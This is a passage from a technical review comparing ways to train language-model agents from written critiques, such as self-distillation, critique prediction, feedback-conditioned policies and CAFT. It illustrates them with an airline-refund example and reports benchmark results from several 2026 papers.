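An answer's weight is the product of this ratio over all its tokens. If the critique made every token in a 500-token answer about 2% more likely, the weight would be about 0.00004. Most second attempts would then have almost no effect on the update, while a rare one could dominate it. The weighting also favours answers that the agent would probably have given without the critique, although the critique was meant to produce a different one. Song and colleagues found that dropping the weights made training more stable and more accurate, despite the bias this introduces.

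### Predicting the critique

An agent can also learn to write the critique. Song and colleagues show the model a task and its own attempt, and train it to reproduce the critic's words by minimising

−log π(c | x, y).

One method adds a loss for predicting the critique to ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the attempt as fixed. Otherwise, the agent could lower the loss by making mistakes whose critiques are easy to predict.

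This loss is most useful when the agent nearly always fails. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, initially solved 0.1% of the problems in a puzzle called Binary Matrix. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail about 99% of the time, and the learner can't tell from eight equal rewards what to change. At a success rate of ε, reliably estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, or about a thousand here. But a critique of a failed attempt contains many tokens, and the learner can learn from every one that it didn't predict.

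Predicting critiques can improve an agent's actions because the same weights do both jobs. To predict that the critic will object to a refund, the airline agent has to keep track of which card paid and which received the money, and it can use the same information when it acts. The odd-one-out agents of Lampinen and colleagues also learned from explanations by predicting them as a side task. Song and colleagues argue theoretically that sparse rewards can leave parts of a model's internal representation almost unchanged, while critique prediction changes them. Their argument assumes a simplified model, a fixed batch of attempts, and critiques varied enough to cover the missing parts.

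In the airline example, the agent would learn to predict the whole critique after a gift-card refund, including the rule and scope that imitation leaves out. But it could learn to predict critiques well and still refund the wrong card, because this loss doesn't directly make the right refund more likely, so the reward has to do that. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the critique is correct, so it would train the agent to predict a wrong critique, such as "You should not have cancelled", just as readily as a correct one.

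Critique fine-tuning, an earlier method, trains a model only to produce critiques, which can make the model perform worse. When Luo and colleagues tried it with brief, general comments, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used more detailed critiques from GPT-4o, which raised a Llama model's average mathematics score from 41.3% to 43.5% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 55.6%.

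Song and colleagues compared both their methods with GRPO. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows first-attempt accuracy in per cent, except for story writing, which is scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
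| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains on two of the puzzles are very large. But ordinary reinforcement learning with critiques in the prompt did nearly as well on Binary Matrix, and all the methods performed fairly similarly on mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback speeds up learning most when the test problems resemble the training problems.

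Some of the advantage over one-attempt GRPO may also come from the critic's greater ability. A 235-billion-parameter critic can pass on knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter learner lacks, while an agent trained on rewards alone gets no help from the critic. A fairer test of the critique's content is to keep the second attempt but shorten the critique. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

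### Conditioning on the feedback

The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues reverses the usual order. The critic comments on an attempt, and training places the comment before the task, between special markers, as if it had been known in advance. The model then learns to produce the attempt that earned the comment, with the loss

−log π(y | x, c).

An agent can train on a failed attempt without anyone correcting it first. If the comment is "The refund went to the wrong card", an airline agent learns to refund the wrong card whenever that comment comes before the request. When a real customer arrives, the airline puts a favourable comment before the request instead, such as "The refund went back to the original payment method", and the agent tries to respond in a way that would earn that comment.

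With enough data, the trained policy approaches

π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the agent before training and p is the probability that the critic would make comment c about attempt y. Suppose the untrained agent refunds the credit card 10% of the time and the gift card 90% of the time. The critic makes the favourable comment after 80% of the credit-card refunds and, by mistake, after 5% of the gift-card refunds. With that comment in the prompt, the chance of a credit-card refund becomes

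(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Luo and colleagues then continue training online. The agent answers with a favourable comment in its prompt, the critic writes a new comment on that answer, and the agent trains on the answer paired with the new comment. In the airline example, one ideal round would raise the 64% to about 97%.

If the agent ignores the comment, the chance of a correct refund stays at 10%. If the critic has the rule backwards and makes the favourable comment after 80% of gift-card refunds and 5% of credit-card refunds, that chance falls below 1%. There is no separate reward to reveal the mistake, so Luo and colleagues require feedback that isn't deceptive, though it needn't be detailed.

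They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with comments from GPT-5-nano. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the online stage. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, the method reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores. The comments therefore worked about as well as the scores, whereas Song and colleagues found that comments had a much larger advantage on their puzzles. The advantage may be smaller here because many of the comments were general verdicts, such as "concise and coherent reasoning", which don't locate a fault.

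Luo and colleagues say that the method doesn't rely on verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering, but their experiments used some of these. In the first stage, they dropped problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, and picked one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining problem. They also used numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

The model learned to respond to the comments. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% with a fully favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one. A standard instruction-following version of Qwen scored between 76% and 78% whatever comment it was told to expect. But comments could have side effects. One comment called an answer correct and clear but mentioned superfluous code. With this comment in the prompt, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the fully favourable comment,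 and accuracy was only 53.9%. In the online stage, praise for concise answers made answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, so the researchers filtered out comments about length.

The airline would face a similar problem when choosing its favourable comment. "The refund went back to the original payment method" suits a cancellation, but placed before a request to change flights, it could lead the agent to override the customer's choice of card. The airline would have to state in the comment which requests it applies to, or choose a different comment for each kind of request.

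## Does a critique change only the faulty part of an answer?

An ideal update would make the airline agent less likely to choose the gift card at the refund step and change nothing else. How close training gets to this depends partly on how the algorithm divides blame for a failed attempt among its tokens.

### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, which is its reward minus its group's average reward. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so a negative advantage penalizes the agent's correct booking lookup as much as its mistaken refund.

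Comparing attempts undoes some of this. In the earlier example, one of the agent's eight first attempts refunded the credit card. That attempt gets an advantage of 7/8, and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight begin with the same lookup, the pushes on that lookup add up to 7/8 − 7 × 1/8 = 0. The pushes on the refund don't cancel, because refunding the credit card gets +7/8 and refunding the gift card gets −7/8 in total.

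Coincidences are harder to remove. If the successful attempt was also the only one in which the agent asked for confirmation, that request gets the same credit as the refund. Averaging over more groups would eventually remove this error, but the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

### A score for each token

Self-distillation can give each token its own score. The same model plays two roles: the student sees only the task *x*, and the self-teacher also sees the feedback *f*. Both assign a probability to each token the student wrote, and the score of token yₜ is

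Aₜ = log p(yₜ | x, f, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. A negative score means that the feedback makes the token less likely. Here are some invented probabilities for the airline agent, with natural logarithms:

| Token | Without the critique | With the critique | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking number in the lookup | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "gift" in the refund | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
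| "credit", which the agent could have written instead | 0.10 | 0.95 | +2.25 |
| "Cancelled" in the message | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

Most of the change is in the refund, but the last row shows how other parts can change too. Although the critique doesn't mention the message, any extra text in the prompt can slightly change the model's wording, and the model also learns that change in training.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built a training method on this score, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It repeats five steps:

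1. The student makes several attempts at a question.
2. The environment returns feedback on each, such as an error message or a list of failed tests.
3. The program builds the self-teacher's prompt from the question plus the feedback, a successful attempt from the same group, or both.
4. The self-teacher computes the probabilities of the tokens in the student's original attempt. It doesn't write a new one, unlike the second-attempt method of Song and colleagues.
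5. An update moves the student's predictions toward the self-teacher's.

The loss is

Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The update changes only the student's side, since otherwise the self-teacher might learn to ignore the feedback. The loss also covers tokens that the student could have written but didn't, such as "credit" in the table. Hübotter and colleagues show that its gradient has the same form as GRPO's, with Aₜ in place of the uniform advantage.

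Their main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They describe a split between unit tests, with a random half used for feedback during training and the full set used to measure accuracy, so some of the gain may reflect practice on the same problems.

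Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses the content of the feedback and assigns credit token by token. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged all the token scores in an attempt into one number and applied it to every token, as GRPO does. This version beat GRPO, and full SDPO beat both. The feedback therefore helped even when the update didn't target the faulty part of the answer, though it helped more with token-level credit.

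The self-teacher can help even when it can't solve the problem itself. On 15 of 19 hard problems, its accuracy was zero at the start of training, even with feedback in its prompt. On the nine hardest, SDPO still found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. A model can apparently identify a bad token before it can write a good program. But the model needs some skill at interpreting feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

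These results provide little evidence about agents. In the closest task, the model had to produce the right tool call for a request, and the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same group. After five hours of training, SDPO scored higher than GRPO with Qwen3-8B (68.5% against 67.7%) but lower with Olmo3-7B (62.1% against 65.0%).

### One equals sign

A blog post from an AI company, Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, shows the token scores on a small program. The task is FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise: list the numbers from 1 to n, but write "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The faulty answer contains this line:

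`if i % 3 = 0 and i % 5 == 0:`

In Python, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one, so the first comparison, which uses `=`, is a syntax error. The researchers supplied this program themselves, along with feedback that there was a syntax error in line 4 and a suggestion that `==` was meant. They then used Qwen3-1.7B to score every token of the program with and without the feedback.

Few tokens changed much in probability, and the largest changes were around the bug. Some correct tokens also became less likely, but by much less. The post colours a token red or green if its score is above 0.1 or below -0.1, which means its probability changed by more than about 10%. GRPO would give every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, including the wrong `=` and the program's three correct comparisons.

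This critique gave the line number and a likely repair, so the model had little to work out. Hübotter and colleagues give an example of feedback that gave less guidance. Asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The scores changed in only a few places, and the self-teacher's preferred alternatives adjusted the end of the range.

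Both examples show where the training signal falls, but behaviour can also change elsewhere. The same weights produce every token, so an update aimed at one equals sign can affect other programs. Each example is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

### Critiques that follow the attempt step by step

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, the paper behind the Gensyn post, tested whether the form of the feedback affects what a model learns. Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. The researchers kept problems that it solved in fewer than 5 of 16 tries and that the critic could also solve, which left 282 for training and 30 for testing. They compared three kinds of training:

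- GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer.
- Self-distillation in which the self-teacher saw a reference solution.
- Self-distillation in which the self-teacher saw a step-aligned critique, written by the larger model QwQ-32B.

The critic received the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It gave a short verdict on each step, copied the correct steps, rewrote the first wrong step in the student's style, and continued the solution to the final answer.

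The student answered each test problem 12 times. The table shows the average share of correct answers, the share of problems where the most common answer was correct, and the share with at least one correct answer.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
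| Step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the critiques than with GRPO, and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solutions. The token scores may explain these differences, and Kara and Ersoy illustrate the scores with three kinds of attempt.

In a fully correct attempt, the critique raised the probability of the student's tokens throughout. The reference solution lowered it almost everywhere because it reached the same answer with different notation and wording. In a second attempt, which contained one wrong step, the critique raised the probability of tokens before the error and sharply lowered it for those around the error, while the reference solution again lowered it across the whole attempt. In the third attempt, the student took a wrong approach from the start, guessing values until it ran out of space. The attempt had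 little worth keeping, so the critic wrote a complete solution of its own, and the critique and reference solution had similar effects.

A short calculation helps to explain the reference solution's broad negative scores. Let p(v) be the student's probability for each possible next token v, and q(v) the self-teacher's. If the feedback doesn't depend on which token the student writes, the average score at that position is

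Σᵥ p(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ) = −KL(p ‖ q) ≤ 0.

Any disagreement, even one about phrasing, therefore lowers the probability of the student's own tokens on average. A reference solution is the same whatever the student writes, so it can make some of the student's tokens more likely but can't raise their probability on average. A critique that quotes the attempt can raise the average because it depends on what the student wrote.

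### What the critic should quote

Whether the critic quoted the student's correct steps mattered a great deal. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the scores on that step were mostly negative, much as they were with a reference solution.

When the critic copied the whole attempt, including the wrong step, and added a correction afterwards, nearly all the scores were positive, so training on them would have reinforced the mistake that the critique described. The method worked when the critic copied the attempt up to the error and then wrote the correct step instead of the wrong one.

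Kara and Ersoy hypothesize that induction heads are responsible. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it. Hübotter and colleagues found a similar effect on programming problems. When they added the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt, the share of the self-teacher's answers that produced the same result as that attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%.

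The full critique of the airline agent has both problems. It mentions the gift-card refund before correcting it, and it doesn't repeat the correct steps. If the effect carries over to tool calls, a better text for self-distillation would copy the lookup and the cancellation exactly, then replace the gift-card refund with the credit-card refund. A human reader would find that tedious, so the best critique for training may differ from the best one for a person.

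### How strong is this evidence?

With 30 test problems, the 5.27-point lead over reference solutions is 19 more correct answers out of 360, and the lead in the last column is a single problem. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on that measure on the test problems themselves, which tends to inflate every method's scores. By the end of training, self-distillation's lead over GRPO in average accuracy was only about 8 points.

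The comparison with GRPO also changes several things at once. GRPO uses a different algorithm, needs eight attempts per problem where self-distillation needs one, and uses no larger model or worked solution. A cleaner test would keep self-distillation and shorten the critique to a bare verdict, as Song and colleagues did.

The two self-distillation conditions are easier to compare because they share an algorithm. But each critique included the repair and the rest of the solution, so the self-teacher got a complete correct answer in both conditions. The conditions differed mainly in how closely that answer followed the student's attempt. The experiment is good evidence that following the attempt closely helps, but weaker evidence that naming the fault does, since a rewritten solution with no verdicts might have done just as well.

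A critique that targets a specific step can also pick the wrong one. One of the paper's own examples asks how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student looked for integer solutions and correctly answered that there were infinitely many. The reference solution counted only non-negative integers, a condition missing from the question, and gave 127. The critic marked the student's fourth step as wrong for ignoring that condition. Training on this critique would teach the student to assume a restriction that only the critic could see. In another example, the critic marked a solution as fully correct although its last step relied on an unproved claim.

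Finally, the tasks were math problems with written answers, and involved no tools or feedback from an environment. An agent's early mistake changes what it observes next, so its later steps may be sensible responses to a bad situation. A critic that copies everything before the error and rewrites the rest would also have to invent tool results.

### What else changes

In a later paper, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) question whether self-distillation teaches what the feedback contains. They gave the self-teacher worked solutions on some runs and only the problem on others. They separately varied whether the model used thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The largest gains came from pairing a thinking self-teacher with a student that didn't think, and self-teachers without solutions often did as well as those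 with them or better. The student mostly picked up a style of reasoning that the model already had.

Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing in training, so part of their lead over GRPO could come from this, although they list thinking mode as on at evaluation. This can't easily explain the gap between critiques and reference solutions, because both conditions used the pairing.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested SDPO and a related method on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The reported gains didn't consistently extend to unseen problems, and the study attributes them largely to overfitting or to the transfer of existing reasoning behaviour. It also found that self-distillation's updates were only weakly similar in direction to updates that directly increase reward, so even a concentrated signal may do little to improve answers.

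The changes can also extend well beyond the fault. In the science and tool-use experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 256 tokens after SDPO and 821 after GRPO. The shorter answers had fewer phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait", and the researchers consider this more efficient reasoning. But models that rely on long reasoning may catch mistakes when they pause to reconsider. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that token-level feedback from a self-teacher with extra information can impair how such models search for an answer.

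The risk seems to depend on the kind of information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes relative losses of up to 17% in thinking models. It argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise it. By that reasoning, feedback about an error is safer than a full solution. Kara and Ersoy's critiques contain both, so they may be riskier than feedback about errors alone.

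The self-teacher may also fail to find the error, because it scores tokens the student has already written without first working through the problem. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier research showing that locating a reasoning error can itself require explicit reasoning. A critique that identifies where the error is would reduce how much the self-teacher has to locate on its own.

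In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) tried to train the self-teacher to interpret feedback better. SDPO's self-teacher changes during training because it shares the student's weights, but SDPO never directly trains it to interpret critiques. Li and colleagues argue that the self-teacher's guidance stops improving once the student has absorbed the easy corrections. Their method, VPD, alternates between two steps.

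The first trains the self-teacher on attempts whose outcomes are known. Each attempt gets a score s = β Σₜ Aₜ, the sum of its token scores times a constant β. For a successful attempt with score s⁺ and a failed one with score s⁻, the loss is

−log σ(s⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − s⁻),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and δ is a running average of the scores. Minimising this loss teaches the self-teacher to find successful attempts more likely after reading their feedback, and failed ones less likely. The second step trains the student to match the improved self-teacher, as in SDPO.

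For the airline agent, the first step would penalise a self-teacher that read the critique and still favoured the gift-card refund. But the loss depends only on the total for the attempt, so the self-teacher could reduce it by making the lookup and the message less likely along with the refund. VPD therefore brings back some of the ambiguity of a bare verdict.

Li and colleagues report that VPD beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier self-distillation on science and programming tasks. On mathematics, and when training started from a base model, VPD delayed the collapse that self-distillation often suffers, but reinforcement learning with plain rewards still performed better. Kara and Ersoy found the opposite on mathematics, but their 30 problems were chosen to be hard for a small student and solvable by its critic, which favours critiques. The sample is also too small to settle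 the disagreement.

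## Do agents improve more from critiques than from corrected actions or bare verdicts?

Kara and Ersoy's critiques included a full correct solution, so their experiment couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the correction. Zeng and colleagues separated the two, working with agents that call tools and deal with customers.

### Four ways to learn from the same mistake

Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), starts with 16 of the agent's own attempts at each training task. The critic, Gemma 4 31B, judges whether each turn was a mistake and whether it affected the outcome. For each mistake, it writes one first-person sentence about the fault, followed by the corrected action. The researchers dropped turns that didn't affect the outcome.

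In the gift-card example, the agent sees the conversation up to and including the refund, followed by a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged its last action as a mistake. It learns to write something like "I refunded the gift card, but the customer had paid by credit card", and then the tool call that refunds the credit card. The critic and the flag are used only in training, not at test time.

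The agent also trains on its sound turns, where it learns to repeat what it did. For a context q and a target text y, the loss is

−w Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | q, y₍<j₎),

where w is 1 for a faulty turn and 0.1 for a sound one. To find out which part of the lesson matters, Zeng and colleagues trained four versions:

| Version | What the agent sees at a faulty turn | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | The conversation before the mistake | The corrected action |
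| Correction only | The conversation, the mistake and the flag | The corrected action |
| Critique only | The conversation, the mistake and the flag | The critique |
| Full CAFT | The conversation, the mistake and the flag | The critique, then the corrected action |

All four use the same attempts and the same notes from the critic, so they differ only at the faulty turns. According to the main text, the critique-only agents never trained on the corrected action. But the appendix calls the critic's whole analysis the critique, and that analysis ends with the corrected action, so the program presumably cut it off.

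### What each version achieved

The researchers tested the agents on 60 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench and on 100 requests from WebShop, a simulated online shop. A WebShop attempt succeeds only if the agent buys a product that meets every condition in the request. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with 16 attempts at each task.

| Test and agent | Before training | Action distillation | Full CAFT | Correction only | Critique only |
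|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
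| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 37.1 | 54.8 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight rows, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Critique-only training also beat correction-only training in all eight, by 5.0 points on average, even though the critique-only agent learned to explain its mistakes without ever practising the right action at those turns.

The last row, Nemotron on WebShop, raises both averages substantially. There, full CAFT scored 27.3 points higher than action distillation, and critique only scored 17.7 points higher than correction only. Without that row, the average lead falls from 8.4 to 5.6 points for full CAFT and from 5.0 to 3.1 points for critique only.

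Half of the leads over action distillation are below 3.5 points, and the table has no error bars. If every attempt were independent, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 2.3 points on τ²-Bench and 1.7 on WebShop, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a lead in all eight rows, which would happen once in 256 times if each row were a coin toss. However, the rows aren't fully independent, because they share a critic and two sets of tasks.

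Nemotron also gained 5.5 points in both environments just from seeing its mistake and the flag before the corrected action. The Gemma models showed no consistent gain from this, and nearly all of their advantage over action distillation came from the critique's words.

### What the critic has to know

Zeng and colleagues had the critic review the same attempts again without its privileged information, which included the customer's hidden instructions. Success on τ²-Bench fell by 12.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B, 7.4 for E4B and 2.6 for Nemotron, an average of 7.5. Replacing the detailed reviewing instructions with a couple of short questions lowered success less, by 6.5 and 2.1 points for the two Gemma models and not at all for Nemotron.

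An explanation from an uninformed critic can help an agent less than a correction from an informed one. The two small Gemma models scored 34.2% and 44.7% after full CAFT with the uninformed critic, but 35.9% and 49.7% after action distillation with the informed critic. Nemotron did better with the uninformed critiques. The 7.5-point loss reflects more than the quality of the explanations, since the hidden information also helps the critic decide which turns to flag and what the agent should have done.

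The value of this information is clearest on WebShop. Gemma 4 31B succeeded 53.1% of the time when it did the shopping itself, but all three smaller agents exceeded 58% after learning from its critiques. It had access to the correct product for each request when it wrote those critiques, so the smaller agents learned from the answers as well as from a larger model's skill.

### Demonstrations, a second round and reinforcement learning

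Developers often train a small agent on complete successful attempts by a larger one. On τ²-Bench, this worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models (50.4% against 46.6%, and 53.8% against 52.1%) but worse for Nemotron (53.3% against 60.3%). On WebShop, all three agents fell to between 15% and 19%, well below their scores before training. They had copied the larger model's searching without learning when to stop and buy, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

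Demonstrations and critiques can also complement each other. The small Gemma models scored 53.7% and 60.1% on τ²-Bench when trained on an equal mix, higher than with either kind of training alone. The same mix lowered Nemotron's score to 56.0%. Of the proportions the researchers tried, Nemotron did best with critiques alone.

A second round of CAFT, with fresh attempts and fresh critiques, improved all four agents on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average and by 10.9 for Nemotron. On τ²-Bench, the small Gemma models gained 1.6 and 3.1 points, but Nemotron lost 1.5 and Gemma 4 31B lost 4.0. Gemma 4 31B was learning from its own critiques, which may have had nothing useful left to add by the second round.

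CAFT also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on three versions of Nemotron: the original model, one trained on demonstrations, and one trained with CAFT. The CAFT-trained model finished about 5 points ahead of both others on held-out tasks. The demonstration-trained model earned higher rewards than the original during GRPO training, but this advantage disappeared on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that it had picked up habits specific to the training tasks, which the rewards then strengthened.

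### What the comparison leaves open

None of the four versions learns from a bare rejection alone. Three of them show the agent a flag, which is a bare rejection, but they always give it a critique or a corrected action to learn as well. The reinforcement-learning runs offer the closest comparison, since GRPO from the original model uses only verdicts on whole attempts. GRPO from the CAFT model needed about 60 steps to match the best score of that run. This suggests that verdicts alone eventually improved Nemotron more than critiques alone, although the verdict-only run took much longer to reach that score than the run from the CAFT model.

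The critique also adds text to the training target, and the added length has its own effect. Suppose an attempt has nine sound turns and one faulty one, every action takes 30 tokens, and each token has a weight of 0.1 in the sound turns and 1 in the faulty turn. The sound turns contribute 9 × 30 × 0.1 = 27 to the total weight and the corrected action contributes 30, or 53%. Adding a 30-token critique raises the faulty turn's share to 69%, the same as halving the weight on sound turns would.

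Nemotron scored 60.3% when sound turns had a weight of 0.1, but only 53.0% at 0.01 and 54.7% at 0.5. The reported sweep used full CAFT, so the versions without critiques might have scored higher with a different weight.

The extra text may matter most on WebShop, where the agent's instructions require it to reason about the page before acting. The corrected action is a single line with no reasoning, so action distillation trains the agent to skip the reasoning at its most difficult moments, while full CAFT trains it to write a sentence first. Part of the large gain on WebShop could come from preserving the habit of writing before acting. The researchers could test this by putting a sentence of ordinary reasoning, with no mention of the mistake, before the corrected action. A critique from an unrelated attempt would be another useful control.

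Finally, Zeng and colleagues measured success but didn't check how else the agents' behaviour changed. One of their experiments hints that training had side effects. They let the critic replace flagged actions during the test and counted how often it did so. On WebShop, it corrected the CAFT agents less often than the untrained ones. With Nemotron, for instance, it made 2.7 corrections per attempt instead of 6.0. Yet with this help, the CAFT agents succeeded only 68% to 75% of the time, compared with 80% or 81% for the untrained agents. The trained agents made fewer of the mistakes the critic could recognise, but they seem to have made worse mistakes of other kinds. On τ²-Bench, the CAFT agents needed less help and also succeeded more often with it.

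Training on sound turns may limit such damage. When the researchers removed all of those turns, Nemotron's score on τ²-Bench fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. In earlier experiments, critique fine-tuning without such turns made some of the mathematics models worse.

### A verdict, an answer or an explanation

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of feedback on math problems. They first trained three models with ordinary GRPO, then collected the training problems that each model still failed in all four of its attempts. Each model retried its failed problems with either a bare verdict that the solution was incorrect, that verdict plus the right answer, or a step-by-step critique written by GPT-4o.

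The table shows how many of these problems the models solved in at least one retry.

| Model, after GRPO | Problems it kept failing | Solved after "incorrect" | Solved after "incorrect" and the answer | Solved after a step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

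The critiques helped agents far more than either short message did. But the last row covers only about 150 problems, of which agents solved 30 with critiques and 13 with the bare verdict.

The paper also reports success per retry. Qwen2.5-7B-Base succeeded in 36.47% of retries with a critique and 2.09% with a bare verdict, but the first rate counts only the 60.06% of failures for which GPT-4o wrote a usable critique. Over all failures, the rate is about 22%. For Qwen3-8B, counting all failures lowers the critique rate from 10.63% to about 5%, not far above the 3.67% it achieved with the answer alone.

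The answer helped surprisingly little. A model given the answer could copy it, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached the right answer in only 1.98% of these retries. Perhaps the models made little use of one-line feedback, in which case the test underestimates how much a verdict or an answer could help.

The step-by-step critiques also contained more than a diagnosis. In the paper's example, about a sphere inside a cone, the critique identifies the equation that doesn't apply, but it also includes the correct approach and the final answer. The model did poorly when given only the answer, which suggests that the answer wasn't the useful part. The experiment can't show whether the model needed the diagnosis or the correct approach.

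### Training on the retries

Zhang and colleagues then turned the retries into a training method called Critique-GRPO. It steps in where ordinary GRPO gets stuck, when every attempt at a problem fails:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, and a grader scores each attempt.
2. If all of them fail, the model retries each one with a critique in its prompt.
3. The program adds a few retries to the group, choosing successful ones where it can. The best ratio was one retry for every seven attempts.
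4. The model trains on the whole group, as if it had written every solution from the problem alone.

A successful retry makes the group's rewards unequal, so the model has something to learn. But it often contains steps that the model would rarely write unprompted. Song and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out the usual probability weights. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the probability p of each token in a retry with p / (p + 0.1). This gives the token's learning signal a weight of

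0.1p / (p + 0.1)²,

which is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.25 for one with probability 0.1, and 0.08 for one with probability 0.01. Using p itself would give weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, and the model would mostly practise what it already did.

The researchers averaged each trained model's accuracy over eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached 42.7% when trained with an improved version of GRPO that used no critiques. It reached 44.6% when it retried during training after seeing the word "incorrect", 45.3% when it also saw the correct answer, and 47.1% when it saw step-by-step critiques. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 64.5%, 66.0%, 66.3% and 68.3%.

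About two-fifths of the improvement appeared with a bare verdict of only seven tokens. That part of the gain came from the retries and the altered weights, since a verdict gives the model little information. In a separate comparison, the altered weights alone added 3.1 points, more than the difference between a bare verdict and a critique.

This difference was 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and five problems account for 1.8 of those points because each benchmark counts equally in the average. The model solved two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and three more of the 40 in AMC 2023, both mathematics competitions. Longer critiques didn't raise the average, which was 46.0% with critiques of about 2,079 tokens and 47.1% with critiques of 683.

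Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it learned from its own critiques, almost the same as when it learned from GPT-4o's. The gain therefore can't come only from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Knowing only where the mistake is

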